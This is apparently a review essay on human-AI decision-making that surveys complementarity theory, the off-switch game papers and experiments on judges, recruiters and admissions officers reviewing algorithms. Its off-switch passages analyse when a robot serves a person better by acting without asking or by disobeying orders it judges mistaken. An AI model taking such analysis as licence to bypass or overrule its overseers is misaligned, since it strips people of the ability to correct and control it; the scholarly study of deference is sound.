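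A court could therefore follow the tool except when the judge is certain. In the table, that rule makes two mistakes, fewer than the judge or the tool makes alone. The judge becomes a reviewer who overrides only obvious errors. The guarantee holds only if she is never wrong when she feels certain.

Records of how the two parties perform together would make better decisions possible. For the cases in the table, they would show that nobody reoffends when one party gives 75% and the other 33%. A rule that released those defendants would get all 18 right. Learning to defer relies on data of this kind. Independent errors can help too. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote among independent jurors, each more often right than wrong, is more accurate than any one of them. But if a judge and a tool both use a defendant's criminal record, their errors are unlikely to be independent.

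The theorem covers only fixed, non-random rules for yes-or-no questions, with all mistakes counted equally. If the goal is instead accurate probabilities, measured by squared error, the average of the parties' probabilities is never worse than the worst party. A rule that fails on some possible set of cases may also still work well in a particular hospital. The theorem applies equally to two doctors or two programs, so it gives no reason to prefer or avoid a team that includes a human.

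### When a team can beat both its members

Complementarity means that a person and a machine do better together than either does alone. Peng and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which most studies of human-AI teams did not find complementarity. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, work out when complementarity is possible. They divide cases into types and assume that, for each type, the team's average error is a weighted average of the person's and the machine's.

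In their example, a doctor and a program rate how severe a disease is on a scale from 0 to 5. The doctor alone is off by 0.75 on average and the program alone by 0.5. There are two equally common types of patient. Each cell below, except in the last column, gives the figure for type 1 and then type 2.

| | Doctor's error | Program's error | Doctor's weight on her own view | Team's average error |
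|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced trust | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 90%, 10% | 0.79 |
| Well-placed trust | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 25%, 75% | 0.53 |
| Well-placed trust, more varied errors | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 25%, 75% | 0.45 |

In the first row, the doctor relies on whichever of the two is worse on a given case, and the team does worse than either alone. In the second, she mostly relies on whichever is better, but the team still does worse than the program alone. Only the third row shows complementarity. The doctor's habits are the same as in the second row, but they help more because her strengths and the program's differ more.

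Donahue and colleagues prove that complementarity is impossible under any of three conditions:

- One party is at least as good as the other on every type of case.
- Each party's error is the same on every type.
- The person gives her own view the same weight on every type.

They also give an exact test for complementarity when the machine is better on average. The covariance between the person's weight on her own view and the machine's error minus hers must exceed the gap between their average errors multiplied by her average weight. This covariance measures how far she relies on herself where the machine is comparatively bad. In the second and third rows, the product is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The covariance is 0.10 in the second row, which is too low, and 0.175 in the third, which is high enough.

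The test also has a consequence for fairness. A team can beat the machine overall only if the person is better than the machine on some type of case, and on that type the machine's advice can't improve her result. In the third row, the doctor's error on type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46 when she uses the program, which would be troubling if those patients mostly belonged to one ethnic group. But the gap in error between the two types of patient falls from 0.8 to 0.02.

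The model assumes that the team never beats its better member on any type of case, so it can't represent a doctor and a program whose combined evidence reveals something that neither could have found alone. Where that happens, complementarity would be easier to achieve than these conditions suggest.

### The off-switch game

All these results assume that the machine will let a person intervene. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when it would have reason to. In the paper's model, a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human reviewer to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the reviewer, but it is uncertain what that is.

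Let U be the value of the action to her, and let switching off be worth 0. Acting at once is worth E[U], the average value of U given the robot's uncertainty. A rational person who knows U will allow the action only if U is positive, so waiting for her is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than acting at once or switching off is worth, and it is more than either if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

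Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting for a person who never errs is worth 6, because she blocks the action whenever it is bad. If she gives the wrong answer at a rate e, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth:

6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e

This falls to 2 when e is 0.4. If she errs more often than that, the robot serves her better by not asking.

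Because the possible gain and loss are the same size, the person's break-even error rate equals the robot's own chance of being wrong. If the robot were 90% sure that the action was good, asking would help only if the person erred less than 10% of the time. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Asking must also take little of the person's time. If every question took up time worth 1 to the person, the break-even error rate in the first example would drop from 40% to 30%.

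People may err less often when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues include this in their model of human error, and find that a robot has more reason to defer to a person when the robot is more uncertain, and less reason when the person is more erratic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. A designer could make a robot defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but this would make the robot less useful.

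### When the person and the machine know different things

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that even a perfectly rational person shouldn't always have the final say. In its example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code is written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

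| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse when her computer has version 1.0, where running the code would be worth −1 on average, and agree when it has version 2.0, where running it would be worth 2. The average result over all four combinations is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs version 1.0 code without asking, since the worst outcome is mild, and asks only about version 2.0 code, which could crash her computer.

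If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and get an average of 2. The assistant could do the same if she told it which version she had. Garber and colleagues prove that whichever party has all the other's information can decide alone, even if both lack some relevant facts. Surprisingly, giving the person somewhat more information, or the machine somewhat less, sometimes makes it best for the machine to defer less often.

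A machine may also misunderstand what the person wants. Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that learns its owner's preferences over time and may disobey an order it takes to be a mistake. How much this helps or harms the owner depends on how rational she is and how accurately the robot models her. If the model omits something she cares about, the robot disobeys too often. For example, a robot that doesn't know she dislikes noise might ignore an order to stop vacuuming at night. If the model includes irrelevant considerations, the robot obeys more often, and still achieves more for her than a robot that obeys every order. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest giving robots a richer model of their owners, so that the robots err on the side of obedience.

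None of these arguments for deferring relies on an impossibility theorem. They depend on whether the person knows something the machine doesn't and how often she makes mistakes, so they can justify leaving one kind of decision to a person and another to a machine.

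## Controlled experiments with human deciders and reviewers

Whether a person should decide or review cases depends partly on how often she is wrong, and about whom. Experimenters can measure this by giving people cases whose outcomes are already known, or by randomly choosing which deciders see a machine's advice.

### Predicting rearrest without a machine

The best-known experiment used 1,000 defendants from Broward County, where the COMPAS dispute began. For *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) paid people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to predict which of them would commit another crime within two years. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of defendants, with their age, sex, current charge and criminal record. After every answer, participants learned whether it was right. Twenty people judged each defendant.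 A second group did the same task but also saw the defendant's race.

Bansak (2019), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reports that the average participant was right 62% of the time, with individuals ranging from 38% to 80%. Taking the majority view of the 20 people who judged each defendant raised accuracy to 67%, or 66.5% when participants knew the defendant's race. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time.

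The participants' mistakes also fell unevenly by race, much as the tool's did. Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* reported that people and COMPAS both had false positive rates close to 40% for black defendants and below 30% for white ones. Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, reanalysed the same predictions. Their accuracy figures imply these error rates, which differ slightly from the original ones:

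| | COMPAS | People not told race | People told race |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, black defendants | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 31% | 25% | 32% |
| False negative rate, black defendants | 26% | 26% | 30% |
| False negative rate, white defendants | 40% | 50% | 41% |

In every column, black defendants who didn't reoffend were more likely than white ones to be wrongly flagged, and white defendants who reoffended were more likely than black ones to be missed. Hiding race didn't prevent this. The gaps were widest among participants who weren't told the defendant's race, but that may be chance, since the two groups of participants were different people. Like COMPAS, the participants relied mainly on age and the number of previous crimes, which can differ between races even when race isn't mentioned.

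The fairness theorem only rules out matching all three figures at once, and here none of them matched. If the base rates were those in Chouldechova's data (51% and 39%), predictions of reoffending by people not told race were right about 63% of the time for black defendants and 56% for white defendants. Replacing COMPAS with these participants would not have removed the conflict, and the same kinds of error would have fallen on the same groups.

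Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, point out that unequal base rates can produce such gaps, which therefore don't by themselves prove bias in either the people or the tool. They also think the experiment made the task too easy. Participants saw only facts relevant to risk, whereas a judge has to pick these out from much other material, and the feedback participants received amounted to training. They earned $1 for the task and another $5 if they were right more than 65% of the time, which may have led some to look up what predicts crime. COMPAS was also significantly more accurate than the average individual, which matters because a bail judge decides alone, not by a vote of 20 people.

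Bansak also found that, if the share of participants who predicted a new crime is treated as a probability, the crowd was overconfident and much less well calibrated than simple statistical models. Calibration was the criterion Northpointe had used to defend its tool.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether combining the crowd's predictions with those of COMPAS would help. Both were right about 49% of the defendants and both were wrong about 19%. They disagreed about the other 32%, and each was right in about half of those cases. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right about 81% of all defendants. But the defendants the crowd judged correctly were much like those COMPAS judged correctly in age and criminal record. Tan and colleagues trained models to combine the two predictions, and these barely improved on the better one. In Donahue and colleagues' terms, there was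 no good way to decide which prediction should get more weight in each case.

### Less feedback and rarer crimes

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 645 participants and changed some of the conditions that critics had questioned. When they kept the original cases and feedback, they got nearly the original result, with participants right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. Without feedback, participants were still right 62% of the time.

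People did much worse at predicting arrests for violent crime. Only 11% of the defendants were arrested for one, so predicting that nobody would be was right 89% of the time, the same as COMPAS. Participants who received feedback reached 83% accuracy by their last ten answers, and those who received none were right only 60% of the time, although the experimenters had repeatedly told everyone the base rate.

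Most of these mistakes must have been false positives. Participants without feedback were wrong in 40% of cases, but only 11% of the people they judged were arrested for violence. Even if participants missed all of that 11%, they must have wrongly flagged another 29% of the total. That is 29 of every 89 people who were not arrested for violence, so they wrongly flagged at least about a third of this group. A judge who made the same mistake would jail many people of every race who would not have been arrested for violence.

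The replication undermines the claim that untrained people predict as well as COMPAS, but it was about accuracy and does not challenge the finding on race.

Lin and colleagues also gave some participants case files with ten more risk factors, such as employment and drinking problems. These helped statistical models rank people by risk but hardly helped participants. In one set of cases, where 9% of people later returned to prison, the half that participants rated riskiest contained 58% of those who returned. The half rated riskiest by the LSI-R, a standard questionnaire, contained 74%. These results count against the idea that a judge predicts better simply because she knows more. But the extra facts all came from the questionnaire, so the experiment didn't test whether people can make good use of information that a tool lacks, such as a sister's offer of a place to live.

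The researchers disagree about how well online participants represent judges. Dressel told Scientific American that people who make these predictions for a living have experience that the participants may have lacked. Lin and colleagues reply, in effect, that judges may learn little from experience because they seldom find out what happened to the people they released. They suggest that courts could record judges' estimates of risk and later show them the results.

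Experiments with professionals give some support to that worry. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on AI in the courts in *Man and Machine*. They describe a bail experiment by Dhami and Ayton in which a simple two-factor rule best predicted the decisions of about three quarters of the participants. They also cite experiments in which judges neglected base rates, as Lin's participants did.

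### Reviewing a biased recommendation

A reviewer starts from a machine's recommendation, so she might correct its bias even if she would be biased when deciding alone. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024).

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant did as many sums as possible in five minutes, as a stand-in for a job. As a stand-in for a loan, each received money that tripled in value and chose how much to return to the lender. They used the results to train programs that predicted who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, among other facts, and favored men strongly and Germans slightly. A "fair" version ignored both.

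The reviewers were 1,411 hiring and banking professionals from the same two countries. The researchers randomly assigned 460 to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from the fair program and 477 to receive advice from the generic one. Each reviewer chose one applicant from each of 12 successive pairs after seeing both applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Reviewers with a program also saw its grade for each characteristic and for each applicant overall. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed. The researchers warned those with the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

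Despite this warning, reviewers followed the generic program as readily as other reviewers followed the fair one. Neither program had much influence. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

That was still enough to change who benefited:

| | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | Favored women | Favored Germans |
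| With the fair program | No clear bias | Bias remained |
| With the generic program | Favored men | Favored Germans |

The fair program therefore reduced gender bias, which here was against men, but not nationality bias. Reviewers who used the generic program didn't remove its bias and ended up sharing it. A rule-setter's decision to leave gender out of the program did more for equal treatment of men and women than the reviewers' power to override the program.

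The reviewers' own preferences also affected their choices. German and Italian reviewers tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and people who had said they favored a certain type of applicant tended to choose that type. This tendency was equally strong with either program and with none. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab, which presented the full report, concluded in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

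The experiment gave reviewers a financial reason to accept discrimination. Most of them would have earned more by following either program than they did by making their own choices. The generic program was about 92% accurate and the other about 85%, though the researchers didn't check either figure on separate data. Reviewers also had only six facts about each person and couldn't ask questions. Some of them doubted that a program could grade an interview at all.

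The study also tested whether gender or nationality affected the choice between otherwise similar applicants, which is a kind of fairness that the fairness theorem doesn't cover. A recruiter can pass that test and still have unequal error rates, because the groups may differ in education or income. So the results show that these reviewers failed to remove a bias, but not how reviewers would handle a conflict between error rates and predictive value.

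### When advice helps

Advice from a machine can improve people's accuracy without making them as accurate as the machine. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, in which participants who saw a risk assessment predicted better than those who didn't, but significantly worse than the assessment alone. The advice reduced false positives for both black and white defendants, but among high-risk defendants it affected the two races differently. An audit that checked only whether errors had fallen in each group could have missed that difference. In another 2019 experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing a machine's advice.

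Reviewers are most useful if they step in when the machine is most wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring a program were less likely to correct its least accurate recommendations than its more accurate ones.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while teams did relatively well at creating content. Teams tended to beat both members when the person alone was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. This fits Donahue and colleagues' finding that a team gains only if people rely on themselves in the right cases. But the meta-analysis was about performance, and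 a team that makes more mistakes overall may still spread them more evenly.

### A trial in a working court

Laboratory participants know that their answers won't send anyone to jail. Imai and colleagues avoided this problem with a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that US courts use to estimate the risks of releasing someone before trial. They randomised whether the judge saw the tool's assessment in 1,891 real cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call it the first randomised field trial of how such tools affect judges' decisions.

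The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation about 70% of the time when the recommendation was available. The false positive and false negative rates for reoffending didn't differ significantly between cases with the PSA and cases without it, and this held across race and gender. Judges may have made most of the matching decisions without the PSA anyway, so the 70% agreement rate doesn't show how many decisions it changed.

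Ben-Michael and colleagues later compared the judge's decisions with what the PSA alone would have recommended. The PSA's recommendations were wrong more often and had a higher false positive rate, which suggests that following them would have led to cash bail too often. This is the clearest experimental evidence in favor of a human case decider, since it comes from real hearings and full case files. But it covers only one tool, and a better one might have outperformed the judge or given more useful advice.

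The trial measured error rates, so it bears more directly on the fairness theorem than the hiring study does. But it compared decisions made with advice to decisions made without it. To find out whether judges correct unfair advice, a court would have to give some of them a tool it knew to be less fair, which would be hard to justify to the defendants.

### Two scores for the same applicant

Lee and colleagues avoided that ethical problem in an experiment at a selective US university. They built two programs that predicted an applicant's chance of admission equally well overall but often disagreed about individuals, because one had learned from an extra year of applications. For each of 19,545 applicants in the 2021–22 cycle, they randomly selected which program's score, from 1 to 10, the admissions officers saw. Since neither program was known to be worse, nobody knowingly put an applicant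 at a disadvantage.

The two scores differed for 14,305 applicants. The university admitted about 4.4% of them when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Larger gaps between the scores didn't consistently produce larger effects, and Lee and colleagues found no clear effect in any demographic group they examined.

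They conclude that the officers were largely insensitive to which score they saw. Their data rule out effects above roughly one percentage point, but at a university that admits so few people, even a one-point effect would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter, from 4% to 5%.

Officers may have ignored the scores, or they may have taken them seriously while allowing for some error. Only the second would count as careful review, and the experiment can't show which happened. The officers used the score, alongside essays and recommendation letters, as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, so they may have felt freer to disregard it than a reviewer who must approve or reject a recommendation.

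The design also can't show whether officers correct a bias that both programs share. Both programs learned from the university's past admissions, so if those decisions had disadvantaged some group, both scores might have disadvantaged it too. Since there is no agreed fact about who deserved a place, nobody can calculate the officers' false positive and false negative rates.

Schechtman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University, and its results are more favourable to human discretion. Lee and colleagues report that the trial estimated advisers plausibly used information the program lacked in about two thirds of the cases where they stepped in. The advisers were offering help, so a mistaken intervention probably did much less harm than a mistaken detention would.

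### Explaining a program's bias

If reviewers don't correct bias on their own, a chart showing them the program's bias might help. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this online with 48 members of the US public, half of them black and half white. Participants granted or denied parole to fictional candidates based on the Broward County data. They decided some cases alone, some with a program's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the program's supposed racial bias.

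For each participant, Daish and colleagues measured how far accuracy differed between black and white candidates, in either direction. This gap shrank from 27 percentage points when participants decided alone to 17 with advice and 11 with the chart. Decisions with the chart were also significantly more equal than decisions made alone on seven of ten measures of differences by race and sex. Daish and colleagues concluded that the explanations had made people fairer.

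But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and small numbers of decisions produce large gaps by chance. Suppose somebody is right 60% of the time about candidates of either race. Over 8 decisions, half of them about each race, her accuracy for the two races will differ by 27 percentage points on average. The same calculation for 16 and 32 decisions gives the last row of this table.

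| | Alone | With advice | With advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Average racial gap in accuracy | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Gap expected from luck alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

The gaps were no larger than completely unbiased participants would have shown. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and found no significant problem with having unequal numbers of decisions across conditions, but the calculation for unbiased participants suggests that this imbalance could explain the whole improvement in the racial gap. A study with the same number of decisions in each condition would show whether it did.

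They also report that the share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% to 63%. The 45% figure is hard to reconcile with 60% accuracy. Half the candidates were reoffenders, so anyone who is right about more than half of the candidates must also be right in more than half of the denials they make.

The program's recommendations were correct only half the time, and the bias charts came from random numbers, so participants could gain nothing by studying either. A chart that described a real program's faults might help more, but it might also be hard to use, since participants rated the version with the chart the least usable of the three.

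Even a clear success would not have tested the fairness theorem's conflict. Daish and colleagues gave black and white candidates the same base rate so that participants wouldn't pick up stereotypes from the data, but this also removed the conflict. Reviewers in Broward County would still have faced it, however well a chart explained the tool's bias.

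## Records of human decisions in courts, hiring and child welfare

Daish and colleagues could give both races the same base rate, but courts, employers and child-welfare agencies can't control the base rates of the people they deal with. Their records show how people decide when base rates differ and mistakes have consequences. These records are incomplete because each decision also determines which outcomes are observed.

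### Missing outcomes

A court finds out whether a defendant would commit another crime before trial only if the judge releases him. Similarly, an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed, and an agency that takes a child into care never learns whether the child would have been safe at home. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. Because a court can't tell how many jailed defendants would have offended, it can't calculate a judge's false positive rate or false negative rate.

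The simplest remedy is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. This assumption fails if the judge responded to something outside the record, such as a gang tattoo, because the defendants she jailed may then have been riskier than released ones with similar records.

A better remedy relies on the fact that many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 80%. A researcher can start with the people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known, and remove those a program rates riskiest until 80% of all the lenient judge's defendants remain. Because the two judges hear similar cases, the researcher can compare the crime rate of this remaining group with that of the people the stricter judge released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju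 and colleagues (2018) used random assignment to compare New York City's bail judges with an algorithm.

A decision also doesn't reveal what the person making it predicted. A judge may send someone to prison because she expects him to reoffend or because she thinks he deserves it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. It is smaller for bail than for sentencing, because the law usually requires bail judges to consider only what the defendant might do before trial.

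### The errors of New York's bail judges

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, studied 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of black defendants. To find out how much of that gap reflected risk, the researchers estimated what share of each group would have missed a court date or been rearrested if everyone had been released. They compared judges' release rates with the misconduct rates of the people they released, then extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. With their most flexible method, they estimated the risk at 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for black defendants. Using a straight line, they estimated 33.8% and 40.0%.

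After allowing for when and where each case was heard, the gap in release rates was 6.8 percentage points. Among defendants who would have behaved the same way if released, it was still 4.2 points. So differences in risk explain only about a third of the gap, and even less under the straight-line method. The 4.2-point gap would disappear only if the black defendants' risk were 51.6%, close to the highest value the data allow.

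Arnold and colleagues combine the two kinds of error into a single measure. Their raw release and misconduct rates also imply separate figures for each:

| | White, flexible method | Black, flexible method | White, straight line | Black, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailed, among those who would have behaved (false positive rate) | 14% | 18% | 15% | 23% |
| Released, among those who would have misbehaved (false negative rate) | 59% | 53% | 60% | 58% |
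| Would have misbehaved, among those jailed (positive predictive value) | 61% | 67% | 58% | 55% |

By either method, judges were more likely to jail black defendants than white ones among those who would have behaved if released, and more likely to release white defendants among those who would not have. ProPublica found the same pattern in COMPAS. But the flexible method also implies that jailed black defendants were more likely than jailed white ones to have misbehaved if released. Anyone who preferred Northpointe's criterion could therefore conclude that the judges were harder on white defendants, so the two organisations' dispute over COMPAS could also have arisen over these judges. Under the straight-line method, the predictive values are closer together, but the gap in false positive rates is twice as large.

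Nobody in the courtroom could have seen this, because hearings usually lasted a few minutes and economists needed five years of records to estimate the error rates. Their estimates still depend on the method used. They also take defendants' risk as given, although policing and discrimination elsewhere may have affected it.

Arnold and colleagues simulated a remedy in which a policymaker gives each judge a separate release quota for each race. They found that it could nearly eliminate the racial gap in release rates between defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The remedy would not satisfy every fairness criterion. Under the flexible estimates, if black defendants faced the error rates that white defendants do now, misconduct among released black defendants would rise from 33% to about 35%, compared with 27% among released white defendants. The policymaker would set the rules,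 and the quotas would reduce judges' discretion in deciding cases.

### Mistakes that the theorem doesn't explain

A judge can fail a fairness criterion and also predict badly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in simulations, Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime, while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court.

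Such gains were possible because the judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole risk range instead of concentrating on the riskiest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release risky people arrested for something minor and jail safe people facing a serious charge. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did at reducing crime, probably because it left out some of their inconsistency.

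Much of the harm in New York was therefore avoidable, and the fairness theorem is no excuse for it.

The case for replacing all the judges is weaker. Ashesh Rambachan analysed the same data with fewer assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic prediction mistakes. Letting a model make the decisions where those mistakes occurred improved outcomes. Whether it should make every decision depended on the weight given to crime relative to detention.

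### Overriding the algorithm

A judge who sees an algorithm's recommendation may still have information that the algorithm lacks. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

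An override may show only that a judge is more lenient than the algorithm's designers. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, the researchers estimated how many of the 85% with the lowest risk scores would have committed misconduct.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69% did worse than random release would have, though the second figure is imprecise. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The estimates also imply that jailed defendants were on average no riskier than released ones, since releasing everybody would have slightly lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants, from 15.9% to 14.7%.

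The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar in the data it used. Their advantage therefore probably came from information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to detain people with out-of-state addresses, which predicted little, and to become harsher after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

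This is good evidence that human discretion can add something. But these judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that included a pretrial officer's notes, so a better program might have used some of the same information. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases helped predict their performance in the second half, but most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise for a court to know which ones to trust.

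Overrides had mixed effects on racial disparities. About a third of the judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm between the release rates of white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller gaps, though they didn't eliminate them, so their accuracy didn't come from more of this kind of unfairness.

### A different trade-off before each judge

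After allowing for differences between shifts, some judges in the same city released just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that leniency can be read as a preference for one kind of error. A strict judge accepts more false positives to avoid false negatives, and a lenient judge does the reverse. A defendant's chance of release therefore depends partly on which judge is on duty, and no legislature chose to have the trade-off vary this way. Studies of asylum courts have found extreme differences between judges who were assigned cases at random.

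The judges also differed in how they treated black and white defendants. In New York, about 87% of judges released white defendants more often than black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, but the size of the gap varied considerably. It was smaller among newly appointed judges, lenient judges and those who saw more black defendants. Arnold and colleagues found that a judge's gap in earlier cases strongly predicted her gap in later ones, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the variation.

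A single judge may not apply a consistent standard. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and his co-authors note in a working paper that the same judge treats cases differently from day to day. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. A defendant arrested just before an election could therefore face a harsher trade-off than one arrested soon after it.

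CCC's *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), the report of a workshop of computer scientists, economists and lawyers, warns that algorithms can turn one person's idiosyncratic errors into systematic ones. If a tool misjudges a man, he will get the same bad score in front of every judge, whereas a second judge might not repeat the first one's mistake. This drawback of uniformity is a reason to offer appeals, but it doesn't make it fair for the standard a person faces to depend on which judge is on duty.

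### Reasons that don't match decisions

Studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review suggest that the reasons judges give are a poor guide to the trade-offs they make. In trademark disputes, US federal courts say they apply tests with up to thirteen factors, but two seem to determine the outcome. Bail judges say they consider charges, criminal history, employment and local ties, but a 1975 study found that they relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

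Sentencing in Virginia shows how a hidden trade-off can defeat a written one. The state gave judges a risk score in the hope that they would send fewer low-risk people to prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges responded to the scores. An earlier version of the paper reports that people with higher scores got longer sentences and people with lower scores got shorter ones. But imprisonment did not detectably fall, public safety did not detectably improve, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

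The judges departed systematically from the tool's recommendations. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool advised, while black defendants got longer ones. Some of this may be defensible, because a sentencing judge can legitimately consider more than the risk of another crime. A judge who spares a man with a job, for example, may be thinking of his family. The longer sentences for black defendants suggest bias and are much harder to defend. The researchers had to infer the judges' aims from thousands of decisions. They also estimated that following the tool strictly would have reduced imprisonment and slightly increased reoffending, so the judges' discretion changed the balance that the legislature had wanted.

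Whoever sets the rules can sometimes shift that balance back. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. Presumably a judge worries less about releasing someone who might reoffend if she can say she followed official advice.

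### Recruiters with and without recommendations

Hiring records from Denmark are more favourable to human review. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal. For each vacancy, a program recommended 100 people from a database of CVs. Recruiters could check the list and then search for more candidates, or skip the list and only search. The database hid candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters.

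The researchers measured fairness by dividing the share of women selected by the share of men selected, so a ratio of 1 is parity. If recruiters contact 7 of every 1,000 women in the database and 10 of every 1,000 men, the ratio is 0.7. The measure is called conditional demographic parity because researchers can restrict the comparison to qualified candidates, but the main results used everyone whose CV was available that month.

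| Candidates | Ratio of women's selection rate to men's |
|---|---|
| The program's top recommendations, unreviewed | 0.70 |
| People recruiters contacted from the program's list | 0.79 |
| People recruiters found by searching after they checked the list | 0.88 |
| Everyone contacted when recruiters checked the list | 0.85 |
| Everyone contacted when recruiters skipped the list | 0.81 |

Reviewing the list made it more balanced, whereas reviewers in the European Commission's hiring experiment ended up sharing the generic program's bias. Selection also became more balanced as recruiters looked more closely. When recruiters worked without the list, the ratio was 0.69 for candidates they merely saw and 0.81 for those they contacted.

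Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and the program together are fairer than either alone. The comparison with the program is convincing because the gap is large. The comparison between checking and skipping the list is less convincing, because recruiters chose which vacancies to check, often by industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The program's top recommendations were already slightly more balanced for the vacancies that recruiters checked (0.71) than for all vacancies (0.70). The ratio for skipped vacancies must therefore have been lower, around 0.68, and that difference could account for much of the small advantage of 0.04 from checking.

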